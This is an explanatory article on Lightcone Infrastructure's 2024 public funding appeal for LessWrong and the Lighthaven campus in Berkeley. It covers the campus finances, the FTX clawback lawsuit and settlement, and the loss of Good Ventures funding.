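# Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 public funding appeal for LessWrong and Lighthaven

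## What Lightcone runs and what it asked for

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It runs LessWrong, a public discussion site on rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence, and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for research on making AI systems act as people intend. It also owns Lighthaven, a conference and residential campus in downtown Berkeley. On 30 November 2024 Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation, asked the public for about $3 million to keep these running for twelve months. In the appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, he wrote that Lightcone had around $200,000 in the bank. He added in the comments that missing the coming mortgage payments on the campus would leave Lightcone with "something close to bankruptcy".

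Lightcone had previously relied on three large funders for most of its money. Two had stopped giving, and part of the third's support was going towards a settlement with the bankruptcy estate of the crypto exchange FTX. According to Habryka, Lightcone had already cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million.

### The websites and the campus

The team that became Lightcone relaunched LessWrong in 2017, after an earlier version had faded. By late 2024 the site had about 20 million page views a year from around 3 million users. Habryka reported four to five times the activity of 2017 on most measures, many of which peaked in 2023, but he called such figures only a "sign of life". He argued that the Alignment Forum made it possible to learn alignment research from public writing. He estimated that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to understand the field from published material,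 if that was possible at all, because people learned so much of it through conversations with a few researchers. He thought that by 2020, 20 to 30 hours was enough.

Lighthaven came later and cost far more. Lightcone first ran an office in Berkeley for a year or two, then bought a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, for $16.5 million and renovated it to create Lighthaven. Habryka put the renovation cost at about $6 million in the appeal and at $7–8 million in a later comment. The larger figure seems to include $1.2 million that Lightcone spent on a neighbouring building, which would explain most of the gap. Lightcone added about $3.5 million of the renovation cost to its mortgage, a loan from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn that then stood at $20 million. The interest is 5 per cent, or $1 million a year.

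Selling the property might not have cleared that debt. Habryka thought $20 million was a fair value for it as a working conference venue, but he expected most buyers to turn it back into an ordinary hotel and pay about $15 million.

The campus earns money by hosting other people's events. In *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, Lightcone Infrastructure offered its seven buildings at roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects it considered good for the world. Lightcone later priced events differently for organisations it already knew. The client named the highest price at which Lighthaven would be as good as its next best option, Lightcone estimated its marginal cost of hosting the event, and the client paid the midpoint between the two figures.

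Habryka used those answers to estimate what the campus was worth. Clients on average valued their events at about twice the marginal cost. A client who valued an event at that level paid 1.5 times the marginal cost, so each dollar of revenue represented about $1.33 of value. He applied that ratio to all events, including those priced in other ways. With about $2.8 million of revenue expected over the next twelve months, he concluded that the campus was worth funding as long as it cost less than about $3.72 million.

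That conclusion holds only for someone who already thinks the client organisations are worth funding, as Habryka said. The amount a nonprofit will pay for a venue depends partly on how much its donors have given it, and is a poor measure of how much good the event does. But the estimate of value to clients may be too low. A client who understood the formula had a reason to give a low valuation, because a higher one raised the bill, and Habryka reported that many organisers revised their valuations upwards after the event.

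### Two interest payments in one year

Habryka asked for $3 million but expected to need only about $2 million in later years. The difference is one mortgage payment. A year's interest of $1 million had been due in early November 2024, and Lightcone had negotiated a delay until March 2025. The next year's interest was due in November 2025, so both payments fell within the period of the appeal. (When Lightcone Infrastructure appealed again in December 2025, Habryka wrote in a footnote that the deferral had run from 2023 to 2024. The main text of the same appeal agrees with the 2024 account.)

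He set a milestone for each million:

- The first million would cover the deferred payment in March and keep Lightcone open until May.
- The second would last until the next interest payment, in November.
- The third, which he labelled "2026", would cover that payment and get Lightcone to the end of the year.

The last label refers to 2025. The third million would have funded Lightcone only until the start of 2026, not through that year.

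Lightcone owned the neighbouring building outright, and Habryka valued it at about $1 million. He was trying to borrow against it, but banks considered Lightcone an unusual borrower. He told readers that anyone who could arrange such a loan would help as much as a donor.

Lighthaven's finances turned out better than he had planned. He had never intended the campus to break even, and had at first expected to need about $1 million a year in donations to cover its losses. The table compares his projections with the results. The last column comes from the December 2025 appeal, in which Lightcone reported total costs of $3.6 million, including interest.

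| | 2024, projected in 2023 | 2024, actual | 2025, projected in 2023 | 2025, projected in November 2024 | 2025, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep, staffing, taxes | $0.8M | $1.6M | $0.8M | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Mortgage interest | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Revenue | $1.0M | $1.8M | $1.2M | $2.6M | $3.2M |
| Result | –$0.8M | –$0.8M | –$0.6M | $0 | –$0.4M |

In 2024, revenue and upkeep each exceeded projections by $800,000, so the loss matched Habryka's forecast. That loss includes interest that Lightcone had not yet paid. In cash terms, the campus took in about $200,000 more than it spent that year, and the $1 million interest bill fell to the following year's donors.

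The forecast for 2025 was too optimistic. Revenue was again higher than expected, by $600,000, but upkeep cost $1 million more than forecast. About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax, for which Lightcone had applied for an exemption. If the application succeeds, the refund would bring the campus close to breaking even for that year.

### Whether donors were paying for the website or the campus

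Several readers cared about one project but not the other. One reader gave $500 and said he didn't give more because he cared about the website, most of the money seemed to be going to Lighthaven, and he worried that the campus would drag LessWrong down with it. He suggested separating the two. Another reader wanted a split for the opposite reason. This reader would have recommended Lighthaven to anyone but doubted that LessWrong did any good.

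Habryka told the first reader that he had it "backwards". He expected the campus to gain or lose a relatively small amount over the year, about $100,000, excluding the deferred interest. LessWrong and the team's other work accounted for most of the cost, so if anything the website put the campus at risk. He thought Lighthaven might help pay for LessWrong in the long run.

Part of the confusion came from how he had presented the numbers. The budget that Lightcone Infrastructure posted in the comments had a line for "Expected Income" of $2.55 million, and at least one reader did not realise that this was Lighthaven's income alone. Habryka changed the label. The request makes more sense once that income is set against the campus's costs:

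- Core staff, six people: $1.4 million.
- Hosting, software and accounting, mostly for LessWrong: about $500,000, as one donor added up the lines.
- Lighthaven's upkeep and the 2025 interest, less its expected income: close to zero.
- The deferred interest from 2024: $1 million.

These come to about $2.9 million. Elsewhere in the comments, Habryka wrote that $2 million of the $3 million in expenses was mortgage payments. Lightcone did have to make both payments, but he forecast that the campus's clients would cover one of them, leaving donors to cover only $1 million of interest.

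A colleague of Habryka's, who posts as kave, then worked out the campus's share. Habryka had guessed that the core team would spend 65 per cent of its time on LessWrong. Kave assigned the other 35 per cent, or $490,000 of the $1.4 million, to Lighthaven and added the deferred $1 million. This put Lighthaven's share at "a hair under half" of the year's money, and well under half in later years.

Habryka and the worried reader were both partly right. The website was the larger continuing expense, but the campus took nearly half of what donors gave that year because they were paying off its 2024 interest. Kave's figure slightly overstates the campus's share, since some of that 35 per cent would have gone to projects other than Lighthaven, but it also relies on the campus breaking even, which it did not do. In the December 2025 accounts, the campus's shortfall and the old interest together made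 up $1.4 million of Lightcone's $3.1 million net spending, or about 45 per cent, and that probably leaves out the core team's time.

Kave also took the reader's worry about risk more seriously than Habryka had. Lighthaven has large costs that Lightcone cannot avoid, so one bad year there would put LessWrong in danger too. Lightcone might also decide to run the campus at a loss if it thought the good done was worth it and expected donors to pay.

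### Why Habryka said donations could not be split

A third reader asked Habryka to separate donations for the existing LessWrong site from donations for new features. He considered the site immensely valuable as it was but doubted that new features were worth paying for.

Habryka said there was no real way to fund only one project. The mortgage payments were fixed, and the staff were mostly generalists who moved between the website, the campus and other work, so a gift marked for one project would not change who worked on what. He estimated that dismissing the specialised software engineers and a third of the core team would cut Lightcone's spending by only about 20 per cent. He did not want to do that anyway, because hiring is expensive and dismissals hurt morale. If someone convinced him that further work on LessWrong was a waste, he would keep the same people and move them to something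 else.

He also disagreed that the site could survive on maintenance alone. The first LessWrong still had moderators, servers and people fixing bugs, but with little new development it missed much of the shift to mobile phones and went into decline. He estimated that the current site would last three or four years if development slowed sharply. The reader found this fairly persuasive and became more optimistic about paying for the work.

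This is a good argument against earmarking in a year when the alternative was near-bankruptcy, but it is weaker as a general rule. Lightcone could have kept separate accounts for the campus and the website, and by December 2025 it was publishing separate totals for the two. Donors could use those totals to see where the money had gone, but not to direct it.

### Staff costs

A pseudonymous reader asked whether Lightcone had considered halving salaries. The budget showed $1.4 million for six people, or about $230,000 each. The reader thought this reasonable for a healthy organisation but hard to defend for one that might not survive.

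Habryka answered that Lightcone had already done it. For the previous six to eight months it had paid its staff about half their usual salaries on average. He had given up his own salary, and at the end of 2023 he had donated around $300,000 to keep the organisation running, mostly from cryptocurrency that had risen in value. He also clarified that the $230,000 was the total cost of employing someone, including office space, food, laptops, insurance and payroll taxes. Average salaries were about 20 per cent lower, which would be roughly $185,000.

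Lightcone's normal policy was to pay people about 70 per cent of what they could confidently expect to earn in a similar job in industry. Habryka did not think he could keep staff at half that rate, about a third of the industry wage, and said he would not feel comfortable running Lightcone that way for long.

His reply implies that the budget assumed salaries would return to roughly their normal level, since six people at half pay would cost well under $1.4 million. On the figures he gave, another year at half pay would have saved roughly $550,000, a large sum beside a target of $3 million. A donor could fairly ask about that, though the saving would have been worth little if the staff had left.

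The same reader suggested charging Lighthaven's clients close to the most they would pay, since they would lose the venue if Lightcone failed. Habryka agreed that the midpoint formula had been generous. Lightcone had already moved towards ordinary bargaining, and he expected to raise prices in 2025 because more groups wanted to book the campus than it could host.

### Why advertising could not pay for LessWrong

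Habryka also considered whether LessWrong could support itself with advertisements. He assumed Google's advertising service would pay about $2 per thousand views, so 20 million views a year would bring in around $40,000. The site cost more than $1 million a year to run. Most of that was the labour of around four people, which he put at close to $800,000, while servers cost about $120,000.

He checked the result against YouTube advertising. Readers spent about 12 million minutes a year on LessWrong. One advertisement every six minutes would make 2 million showings, which would earn $30,000 at $15 per thousand. Sponsorship might double or triple that.

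Buying the same attention would cost far more than LessWrong could earn by selling it. At $2 a click, a common price for American readers, an advertiser would pay about $40 million for 20 million visits. Habryka offered this as a hint that the site is worth more than it could earn. The hint is weak because the price of a click reflects what companies hope to sell to the person who clicks, and LessWrong doesn't sell anything.

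His last comparison used the revenue that social networks make from each American user. He guessed that LessWrong had between 3,000 and 30,000 active users, as those companies define them. They would bring in $75,000 to $750,000 a year at Reddit's rate, which is still less than the site costs, and $600,000 to $6 million at Facebook's.

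## The FTX grants, the lawsuit and the settlement

With advertising ruled out, Lightcone depended on donors. One of the largest in 2022 was the FTX Future Fund, a grant programme that Sam Bankman-Fried financed through his crypto exchange, FTX. It gave Lightcone about $4 million that year. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate, which collects money for the people FTX owes, later demanded the grants back. Lightcone paid the estate $1.7 million to end the dispute and spent roughly $600,000 on legal fees.

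### How an estate can reclaim a grant

Lawyers call such a demand a clawback. The FTX estate relied on section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets an estate undo certain transfers a company made in the two years before its bankruptcy. The estate can do this by showing either that the company meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that it was insolvent and got less than reasonably equivalent value in return. A supplier that sold computers to FTX at a fair price could keep the payment, because FTX got the computers. A charity usually has no such defence, because its donor gets nothing that could help pay creditors.

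The estate can claim the value of the grant even after the charity has spent the money. The law protects a recipient who acted in good faith only to the extent that the recipient gave something of value in return.

Congress passed an exception for charitable gifts in 1998, but it covers gifts from individuals, not from companies or foundations. Habryka wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he thought it should cover those too, and called bankruptcy law "kind of broken" on this point. He added that several judges had called for reform after ruling against nonprofits.

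A commenter who knew the statute doubted that a wider exception would have protected Lightcone, because the exception does not apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors. FTX had also sent Lightcone all of the money within about seven months. If the law protected gifts made so close to a bankruptcy, the owners of a failing company would have a reason to give its money away before creditors could reach it. The commenter also thought the victims deserved something, since a charity had at least got some use from the money and they had got none. These are good reasons for clawbacks, but they don't determine how much a charity should pay once it has spent the money.

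### The 2022 grants and the hotel deposit

Lightcone was not yet a separate charity. It was a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that acted as its fiscal sponsor, meaning that CFAR received grants on Lightcone's behalf. The estate therefore dealt with CFAR. Its complaint to the court gave these dates for the money, all in 2022:

- 3 March: a $2 million grant.
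- 13 July and 18 August: $500,000 each time to a title company, as a deposit on the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven.
- 8 July and 20 September: further transfers, which must come to about $400,000.
- 3 October: a $1.5 million grant for Lightcone's general support, in ten transfers.

The total is $4.9 million. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024), which drew on reporting by the *Guardian*, listed the March grant, then 14 transfers worth $2.9 million, and "an additional" $1 million for the deposit, which would make $5.9 million, more than the estate was asking for. The deposit was almost certainly among the 14 transfers, since ten on 3 October, two for the deposit and one on each of the other two dates make exactly 14. Without the deposit, the grants come to $3.9 million, which matches Habryka's figure of about $4 million. The two sides agreed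 on how much FTX had sent, but not on whether Lightcone had ever received the deposit.

FTX had meant the deposit as a loan, to be repaid once Lightcone had financing for the hotel. The sale closed on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy. According to Habryka, the title company was about to return the money when FTX collapsed, and none of his contacts at FTX remained to arrange the transfer. The title company tried to reach North Dimension, the FTX-linked company that had sent the money, at its usual address but failed. After a few weeks it asked Lightcone for advice, and Lightcone passed on the contact details it had.

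In its complaint, the estate said that FTX's records showed no repayment by CFAR or Lightcone. That is consistent with Habryka's account, in which the title company still had the money. Protos reported that he told the news site SFGate in 2024 that this was his guess, but he didn't know. His description of the settlement later that year doesn't mention the deposit, so it is unclear whether the estate ever collected it.

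### Whether FTX money paid for Lighthaven

The estate alleged "upon information and belief" that Lightcone had used a material portion of the October grant to buy and renovate the hotel. This is the usual wording when a plaintiff suspects something but has not yet seen the other side's accounts. Habryka told the *Guardian*, "No FTX funds were used in the purchase of Lighthaven."

The evidence on the purchase price favours Habryka. According to the estate's own complaint, Tallinn's mortgage loan, made through the Singapore company Slimrock Investments, covered the full price of the hotel. County property records are consistent with this. *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, a reader's question on LessWrong, points out that the records list Slimrock under an "assignment of rents", which suggests that it was the lender. The same reader found Slimrock on a list of FTX's creditors, but that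 suggests only that FTX may have owed it money. FTX did help Lightcone buy the hotel, however, by putting up the deposit while Lightcone arranged the purchase.

It is harder to say who paid for the renovation, which cost at least $2.5 million more than the mortgage covered. Habryka said that the FTX grants had gone mostly to LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Lightcone's earlier office. But the October grant was for general support, and Lightcone could use it for any charitable purpose. Even if Lightcone spent all of it on the office and the websites, that would have freed other money for the building. In the 2024 appeal, Lightcone made the narrower, more defensible claim that FTX never gave money "directly" for Lighthaven, though FTX did encourage Lightcone to expand aggressively.

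### Unanswered letters and a rejected offer

The estate said that CFAR ignored its approaches for months in 2023 and replied only after the estate filed a motion in October to obtain information. Lever (2023) reported on 13 November, in *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena*, that CFAR had then asked the judge to throw out the estate's subpoena.

Habryka admitted leaving at least some of the letters unanswered. Everyone he spoke to had told him to get a lawyer first, and he spent several months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers. As he remembered it, all of them advised him to wait, because they did not know whether the estate was in a position to settle, and they warned him that the estate would use anything he said against him. By 2024 he thought following this advice had been "kind of a mistake". He also said a lawyer's advice was generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour,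 although he did not feel very guilty about his own decision.

One commenter asked why Lightcone had not returned money that might have come from fraud. Habryka replied that he probably would have done so if he could. By the time the fraud was clear, Lightcone had spent the money or committed it in contracts. It ran out of cash in early 2023, after paying its renovation bills, and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. That year he asked his two largest remaining funders for money to give to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, refused. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed mainly by Tallinn, gave Lightcone barely enough to cover existing bills.

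Before the estate sued, Lightcone offered it about $700,000, out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka said that the estate rejected this without a counter-offer, and that the offer exceeded the money Lightcone had not yet spent or committed when FTX collapsed. A rough calculation makes the second claim plausible. Lightcone was spending around $8 million a year before its cuts, or about $150,000 a week. At that rate it would have used about $850,000 of the October grant by the day of the bankruptcy, leaving $650,000 if the earlier grants were already gone.

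The offer came to about 17.5 cents for each dollar of grants. A commenter questioned whether Lightcone's ability to pay was the right measure of a fair offer, since the estate also had claims against CFAR and the company that owned the hotel, and asked whether the offer would have settled those claims too. Habryka declined to answer because he was worried about losing legal privilege. If the offer covered only Lightcone, it was most of what Lightcone had. If it also covered the hotel, the estate had more reason to seek a larger payment, though perhaps not much more, since selling the hotel might not have raised enough to pay off the mortgage.

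The estate sued in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists four defendants: CFAR, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC (the company that owned the hotel), the FTX Foundation and Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. Habryka had set up Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. for future projects, and by his account it had never done more than receive a $50 deposit from him.

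The FTX estate wanted roughly $5 million in donations returned (Lever, 2024, *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations*). The two sides agreed in June to give the defendants more time to respond. In July the nonprofit asked the court to dismiss the case as "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*).

### What the settlement cost

The two sides settled before the 2024 appeal. The terms are known only from Habryka. He said that Lightcone had returned "around half" of its FTX funding, but the $1.7 million it returned was about 44 per cent of the $3.9 million it had received. Legal fees came to another 15 per cent. Together, the repayment and fees equalled nearly 60 per cent of the grants, most of which Lightcone had spent two years earlier.

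The estate got $1 million more than Lightcone had first offered, minus what the estate spent on the lawsuit. Habryka wrote that the legal defence had taken most of his energy in 2023. He put off starting a research institute to replace Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed, because the lawsuit made Lightcone a bad home for new projects.

Lightcone could not have paid $1.7 million from its own reserves. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the money as an advance on future grants. In return, Tallinn would pay only half of any grant that SFF's evaluators recommended for Lightcone, until the withheld halves totalled $1.29 million. The remaining $410,000 was in effect a gift. Habryka's only explanation for the lower figure was that the negotiations had been complicated and that Tallinn thought it fairer.

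Suppose that SFF's evaluators recommended $1 million for Lightcone three times in a row:

| Recommendation | Lightcone receives | Withheld | Left to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1M | $500,000 | $500,000 | $790,000 |
| Second $1M | $500,000 | $500,000 | $290,000 |
| Third $1M | $710,000 | $290,000 | $0 |

SFF would have to recommend a total of $2.58 million before Lightcone could again receive its grants in full. This arrangement is less of a burden than an ordinary loan, because Lightcone owes nothing in a year when SFF recommends nothing. But it reduced Lightcone's income from its last large funder.

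The arrangement also affected donors to Lightcone's next public appeal, in December 2025. SFF offered to match part of the first $2.6 million that other people donated. Lightcone had applied for a 25 per cent match, but SFF withheld half of its money, so the actual rate was 12.5 per cent. If Lightcone raised the full $2.6 million, it would receive $325,000 from SFF, and another $325,000 would count towards the $1.29 million. Habryka expected this to bring Lightcone very close to receiving its SFF grants in full again, so SFF must already have withheld most of the total.

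### What other recipients repaid

Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism organisations, returned all its FTX money. *Habryka's quick takes* reported that its US branch had asked the court to approve a $22.5 million settlement, equal to everything the branch had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. A reply said that the money was already secured and that no new donations would go towards the settlement.

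If Habryka guessed right, Open Philanthropy paid for another charity's settlement but refused to help with Lightcone's. That would explain much of why the other charity repaid 100 per cent and Lightcone repaid 44 per cent. It would also mean that Lightcone had more trouble paying, even though its bill was smaller.

The FTX estate did not sue most grant recipients. It collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without a lawsuit. Its lawyers started with the largest donations and worked down, and they concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. The claim against Lightcone was for nearly $5 million, which made it well worth pursuing.

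Some groups that went to court may have done better. *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that the estate had agreed to drop claims worth about $28.75 million against six political organisations. Such agreements often involve a payment, though, so the six may not have kept all of the money.

Fighting on could also have taken years. The estate sued another nonprofit, the Goodly Institute, in 2024, and the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026) shows that the court was still dealing with a request to dismiss that case in February 2026. Lightcone had filed a similar request in July 2024, but it had so little cash that it could hardly have waited that long.

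## Good Ventures' exit and the funders that remained

In June 2024, a month after the FTX estate sued, Lightcone also lost access to funding from Good Ventures, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures was ending its funding for several kinds of work, including "rationality community building", which covers much of what Lightcone does. Lightcone was left with one of its three largest funders.

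### Who chose the grants and who paid for them

Lightcone had applied to Open Philanthropy, whose staff studied applicants and recommended grants for Good Ventures to pay for. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a post by one of Open Philanthropy's staff, recalled that people used to say Open Philanthropy was "funding" a project when it had only referred the grant to Good Ventures, because Good Ventures almost never turned one down.

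Lightcone received two rounds of support this way:

- September 2022: $4.5 million over two years, which Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* lists as general support.
- October 2023: $2.96 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) divides this into $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. The date comes from the donor's own record, Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023).

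In its June 2024 announcement, Good Ventures said that the areas it was leaving made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It would also stop expanding into new causes by default. Good Ventures said that it, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. Habryka told him that most of Open Philanthropy's staff would now feel unable to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the share was non-trivial, but not that the change was "huge", as Habryka had called it.

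The 2023 grants to Lightcone averaged just under $1.5 million a year. That was well under 1 per cent of the hundreds of millions of dollars Good Ventures gives away each year, but about half of Lightcone's reduced budget of $3 million. About $1.3 million a year was for LessWrong and new projects, which was roughly what the website cost to run.

The 2023 grants nominally lasted until about October 2025. Lightcone had probably already received all the money, because its budget for the year after the appeal included no income from them. If so, Good Ventures' exit removed any chance of a renewal but did not cancel a payment that Lightcone was counting on.

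Good Ventures published no list of the areas it was leaving. Several groups described how the exit affected them in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024), a question on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Shrimp Welfare Project had received 80 to 90 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy. The Navigation Fund promised to fill the gap until the end of 2026, about a year after the old grant was due to end. It made similar promises to Wild Animal Initiative and to the research group Rethink Priorities for its work on insects. Rethink Priorities still lacked secure funding for other work on invertebrates and wild animals. These groups had found another large funder for part of their work, while Lightcone turned to the public.

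### The competing explanations

Good Ventures said that it had expanded quickly and that each new area took up its leaders' time and energy, so it wanted to concentrate on work they felt "more bought in" to. It added that its decision to drop some grantees was "not reflective of the value of their work".

Habryka put more weight on reputation. In the 2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure said that Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding anything with "unacceptable reputational costs" for Moskovitz. In a 2025 podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, projects had to be obviously low-risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written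 response.

Moskovitz had already discussed his reasons at length on the Effective Altruism Forum, where his comments now appear without his name because he later deleted his account. At first he called Habryka's guess "basically right", but said the wider movement was harmed too. His example was research on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, which he thought could make people associate AI safety with "Terminator scenarios".

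Moskovitz withdrew that comment when readers took it as an admission that the decision was about public relations. Habryka had guessed that the decision concerned work that damaged reputation or was "weird" in a way that caused other problems, and Moskovitz had meant to agree with this broader explanation. He listed energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence as things he had less of than money.

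Moskovitz's reasons also differed by area. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time and was still not convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows and pigs. He objected to some of what he had been funding in the rationality community. Rationalists value "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from its author's other beliefs. Moskovitz thought that this brought in people with fringe opinions as long as they had one view that was both unpopular and true. He was tired of learning that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", he wrote, even if supporting it seemed likely to do more good than harm.

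Habryka thought this described the community poorly, as he considered it very selective about whom it respected. He himself had found many people on LessWrong "despicable", but saw his job as letting readers reach their own conclusions about them.

Of the reasons Moskovitz gave, this one fits Lightcone best, because its two main projects, a forum and a conference venue, both give people a platform. A shortage of attention cannot be the whole explanation, because Moskovitz could have let Open Philanthropy decide, as Habryka urged. Moskovitz replied that he had disagreed with the results too often to do that. He had first tried to deal with individual grants, but could not tell in advance which ones he would regret. Habryka called the new policy a "blacklist", and Moskovitz accepted that it worked in "broad strokes".

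Reputation did matter to Moskovitz, though. He had once suggested giving money to an independent endowment so that someone else would be responsible for controversial grants, but Open Philanthropy's team told him that critics would blame him anyway. As an example, he said that many San Francisco residents associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he had funded a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin.

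Another reader doubted that the cuts would help much, since most of the bad press had been about areas Good Ventures was keeping. Moskovitz expected plenty of criticism to continue but thought that less exposure would reduce it. Habryka thought that less exposure would also reduce support. He believed that unusual work had attracted other large donors, including Tallinn, while Moskovitz suspected that it had put more donors off, though neither had much evidence.

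### Whether merit played a part

In the appeal, Habryka wrote that none of Lightcone's past funders had come to see it as less cost-effective. He believed that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety considered LessWrong "very much worth funding" and Lightcone's other projects at least promising. This was central to his case, because a project that lost funding for reasons unrelated to its cost-effectiveness would be an unusually good opportunity for other donors.

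The 2023 exit grant makes this less convincing for the projects other than LessWrong, because Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding them at least eight months before Good Ventures made its announcement. Habryka wrote in June 2024 that Lightcone had last applied about 14 months earlier, and that after six months of delays Open Philanthropy told him it would fund only LessWrong. He would have heard this around October 2023, when Good Ventures recorded the grant. By his account, Open Philanthropy never asked how much the other projects would cost, so he guessed that it had not seriously considered them.

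That refusal may not have been based purely on merit either. If Moskovitz's concerns began in mid-2023, as Habryka later said, they could already have influenced it. An anonymous commenter suspected, from conversations with people who dealt with Open Philanthropy's leaders, that some of those leaders wanted to drop the same areas as Good Ventures. Berger said the decision to drop them was Good Ventures' own.

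Habryka has a better case on LessWrong. Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of the Lightcone grants and thought well of the site, wrote that Good Ventures exited before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew its support, or for how much, and that he was not sure what it would have decided. Lightcone lost the chance of a renewal because of Good Ventures, but nobody can say how much money that chance was worth.

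### The argument over who caused the dependence on one donor

In his post about the announcement, Berger warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes. He wanted other donors to fund some of the areas that Good Ventures was leaving.

Habryka found this hard to take because he had spent years on projects meant to bring in more donors. The two main ones were Lightspeed Grants, a grant programme that Lightcone ran, and the software behind SFF. He said Open Philanthropy had refused to fund the projects and had repeatedly discouraged him from working on them. He thought it was largely responsible for how centralised funding had become.

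Another commenter asked why Open Philanthropy should have paid for any of this. The commenter argued that Tallinn already wanted to give away large sums, so he was the natural person to fund the system that helped him do it, and that money from Open Philanthropy would only have made the programmes less independent. Habryka replied that he had asked only for development and running costs, not for money to hand out, and that Lightspeed was also supposed to attract other donors. He admitted that leaving the costs to Tallinn was "not a crazy decision", but said that the discouragement had mattered more than the refusals. Much of that discouragement came up in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them, so it is difficult for others to check.

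Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka, and he accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time and energy that people had lost. He said that when FTX appeared, it had felt as though more large donors were coming, and that he became fixated on the problem again after FTX collapsed.

After his apology, it was still unclear whether Habryka's programmes would have found new donors. Lightspeed might have found some, but it still depended on Tallinn when Habryka cut back his work on it. Open Philanthropy was also only one cause of the problem. One commenter blamed many senior people in effective altruism for discouraging others from taking well-paid jobs in order to donate. He had given that advice himself and regretted it.

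### SFF and Tallinn's several roles

Once or twice a year, a changing group of evaluators proposes how SFF, Lightcone's remaining large funder, should divide the money. These evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, are usually people Tallinn respects. They use the S-Process, a system Lightcone helped build that combines the judgements of many evaluators and funders. By Habryka's count, the S-Process had distributed more than $100 million over five years.

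SFF does not let evaluators recommend money for organisations they have close ties to. Habryka estimated that this rule had historically excluded about half of the evaluators from recommending Lightcone, because so many were friends with him and his colleagues.

As a simplified example, suppose that SFF has ten evaluators, each of whom would give Lightcone $200,000. If five cannot take part, the total recommendation falls from $2 million to $1 million. Under the FTX settlement arrangement, Tallinn then withholds half, and Lightcone receives $500,000. In practice, some of the excluded evaluators might have recommended nothing.

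The rule makes sense because SFF's evaluators and applicants know one another so well, especially when an applicant helped build the fund's software. But in a small field, the people who know an organisation's work best are often its friends, so SFF also loses some of its best-informed judgements.

Tallinn financed SFF and had helped pay the FTX settlement. He was also Lighthaven's mortgage lender, so some of his donations could come back to him as interest. These roles gave him a great deal of power over Lightcone because he could affect its income and its largest fixed cost.

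He also had a financial reason to keep it going, since he could lose about $5 million in a default if Lighthaven sold for as little as Habryka feared. From what is known, he was lenient about both the deferred interest and the settlement.

### Other funds and individual donors

Habryka had conflicts of interest with the smaller grantmakers that might have helped. Over the previous five years he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks such as those from AI. Lightcone had therefore never applied to it or to its sister fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. Habryka was confident, though this is untested, that both would have judged an application favourably if he had never been involved. He had also felt uncomfortable about seeking money from Lightspeed Grants because Lightcone ran it.

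Individual donors had already kept Lightcone going once. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, each gave $1 million. The writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Together the four gave more than two-thirds of what Lightcone was now seeking for a year, but they had not committed to giving again.

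### How Habryka reached one sixth

Habryka estimated that Lightcone had about one sixth of its 2022 funding left. He treated the three large funders as equal. FTX and Good Ventures accounted for two thirds, which was gone. SFF accounted for the remaining third, and half of that would go towards the FTX settlement:

1 − 2/3 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/6

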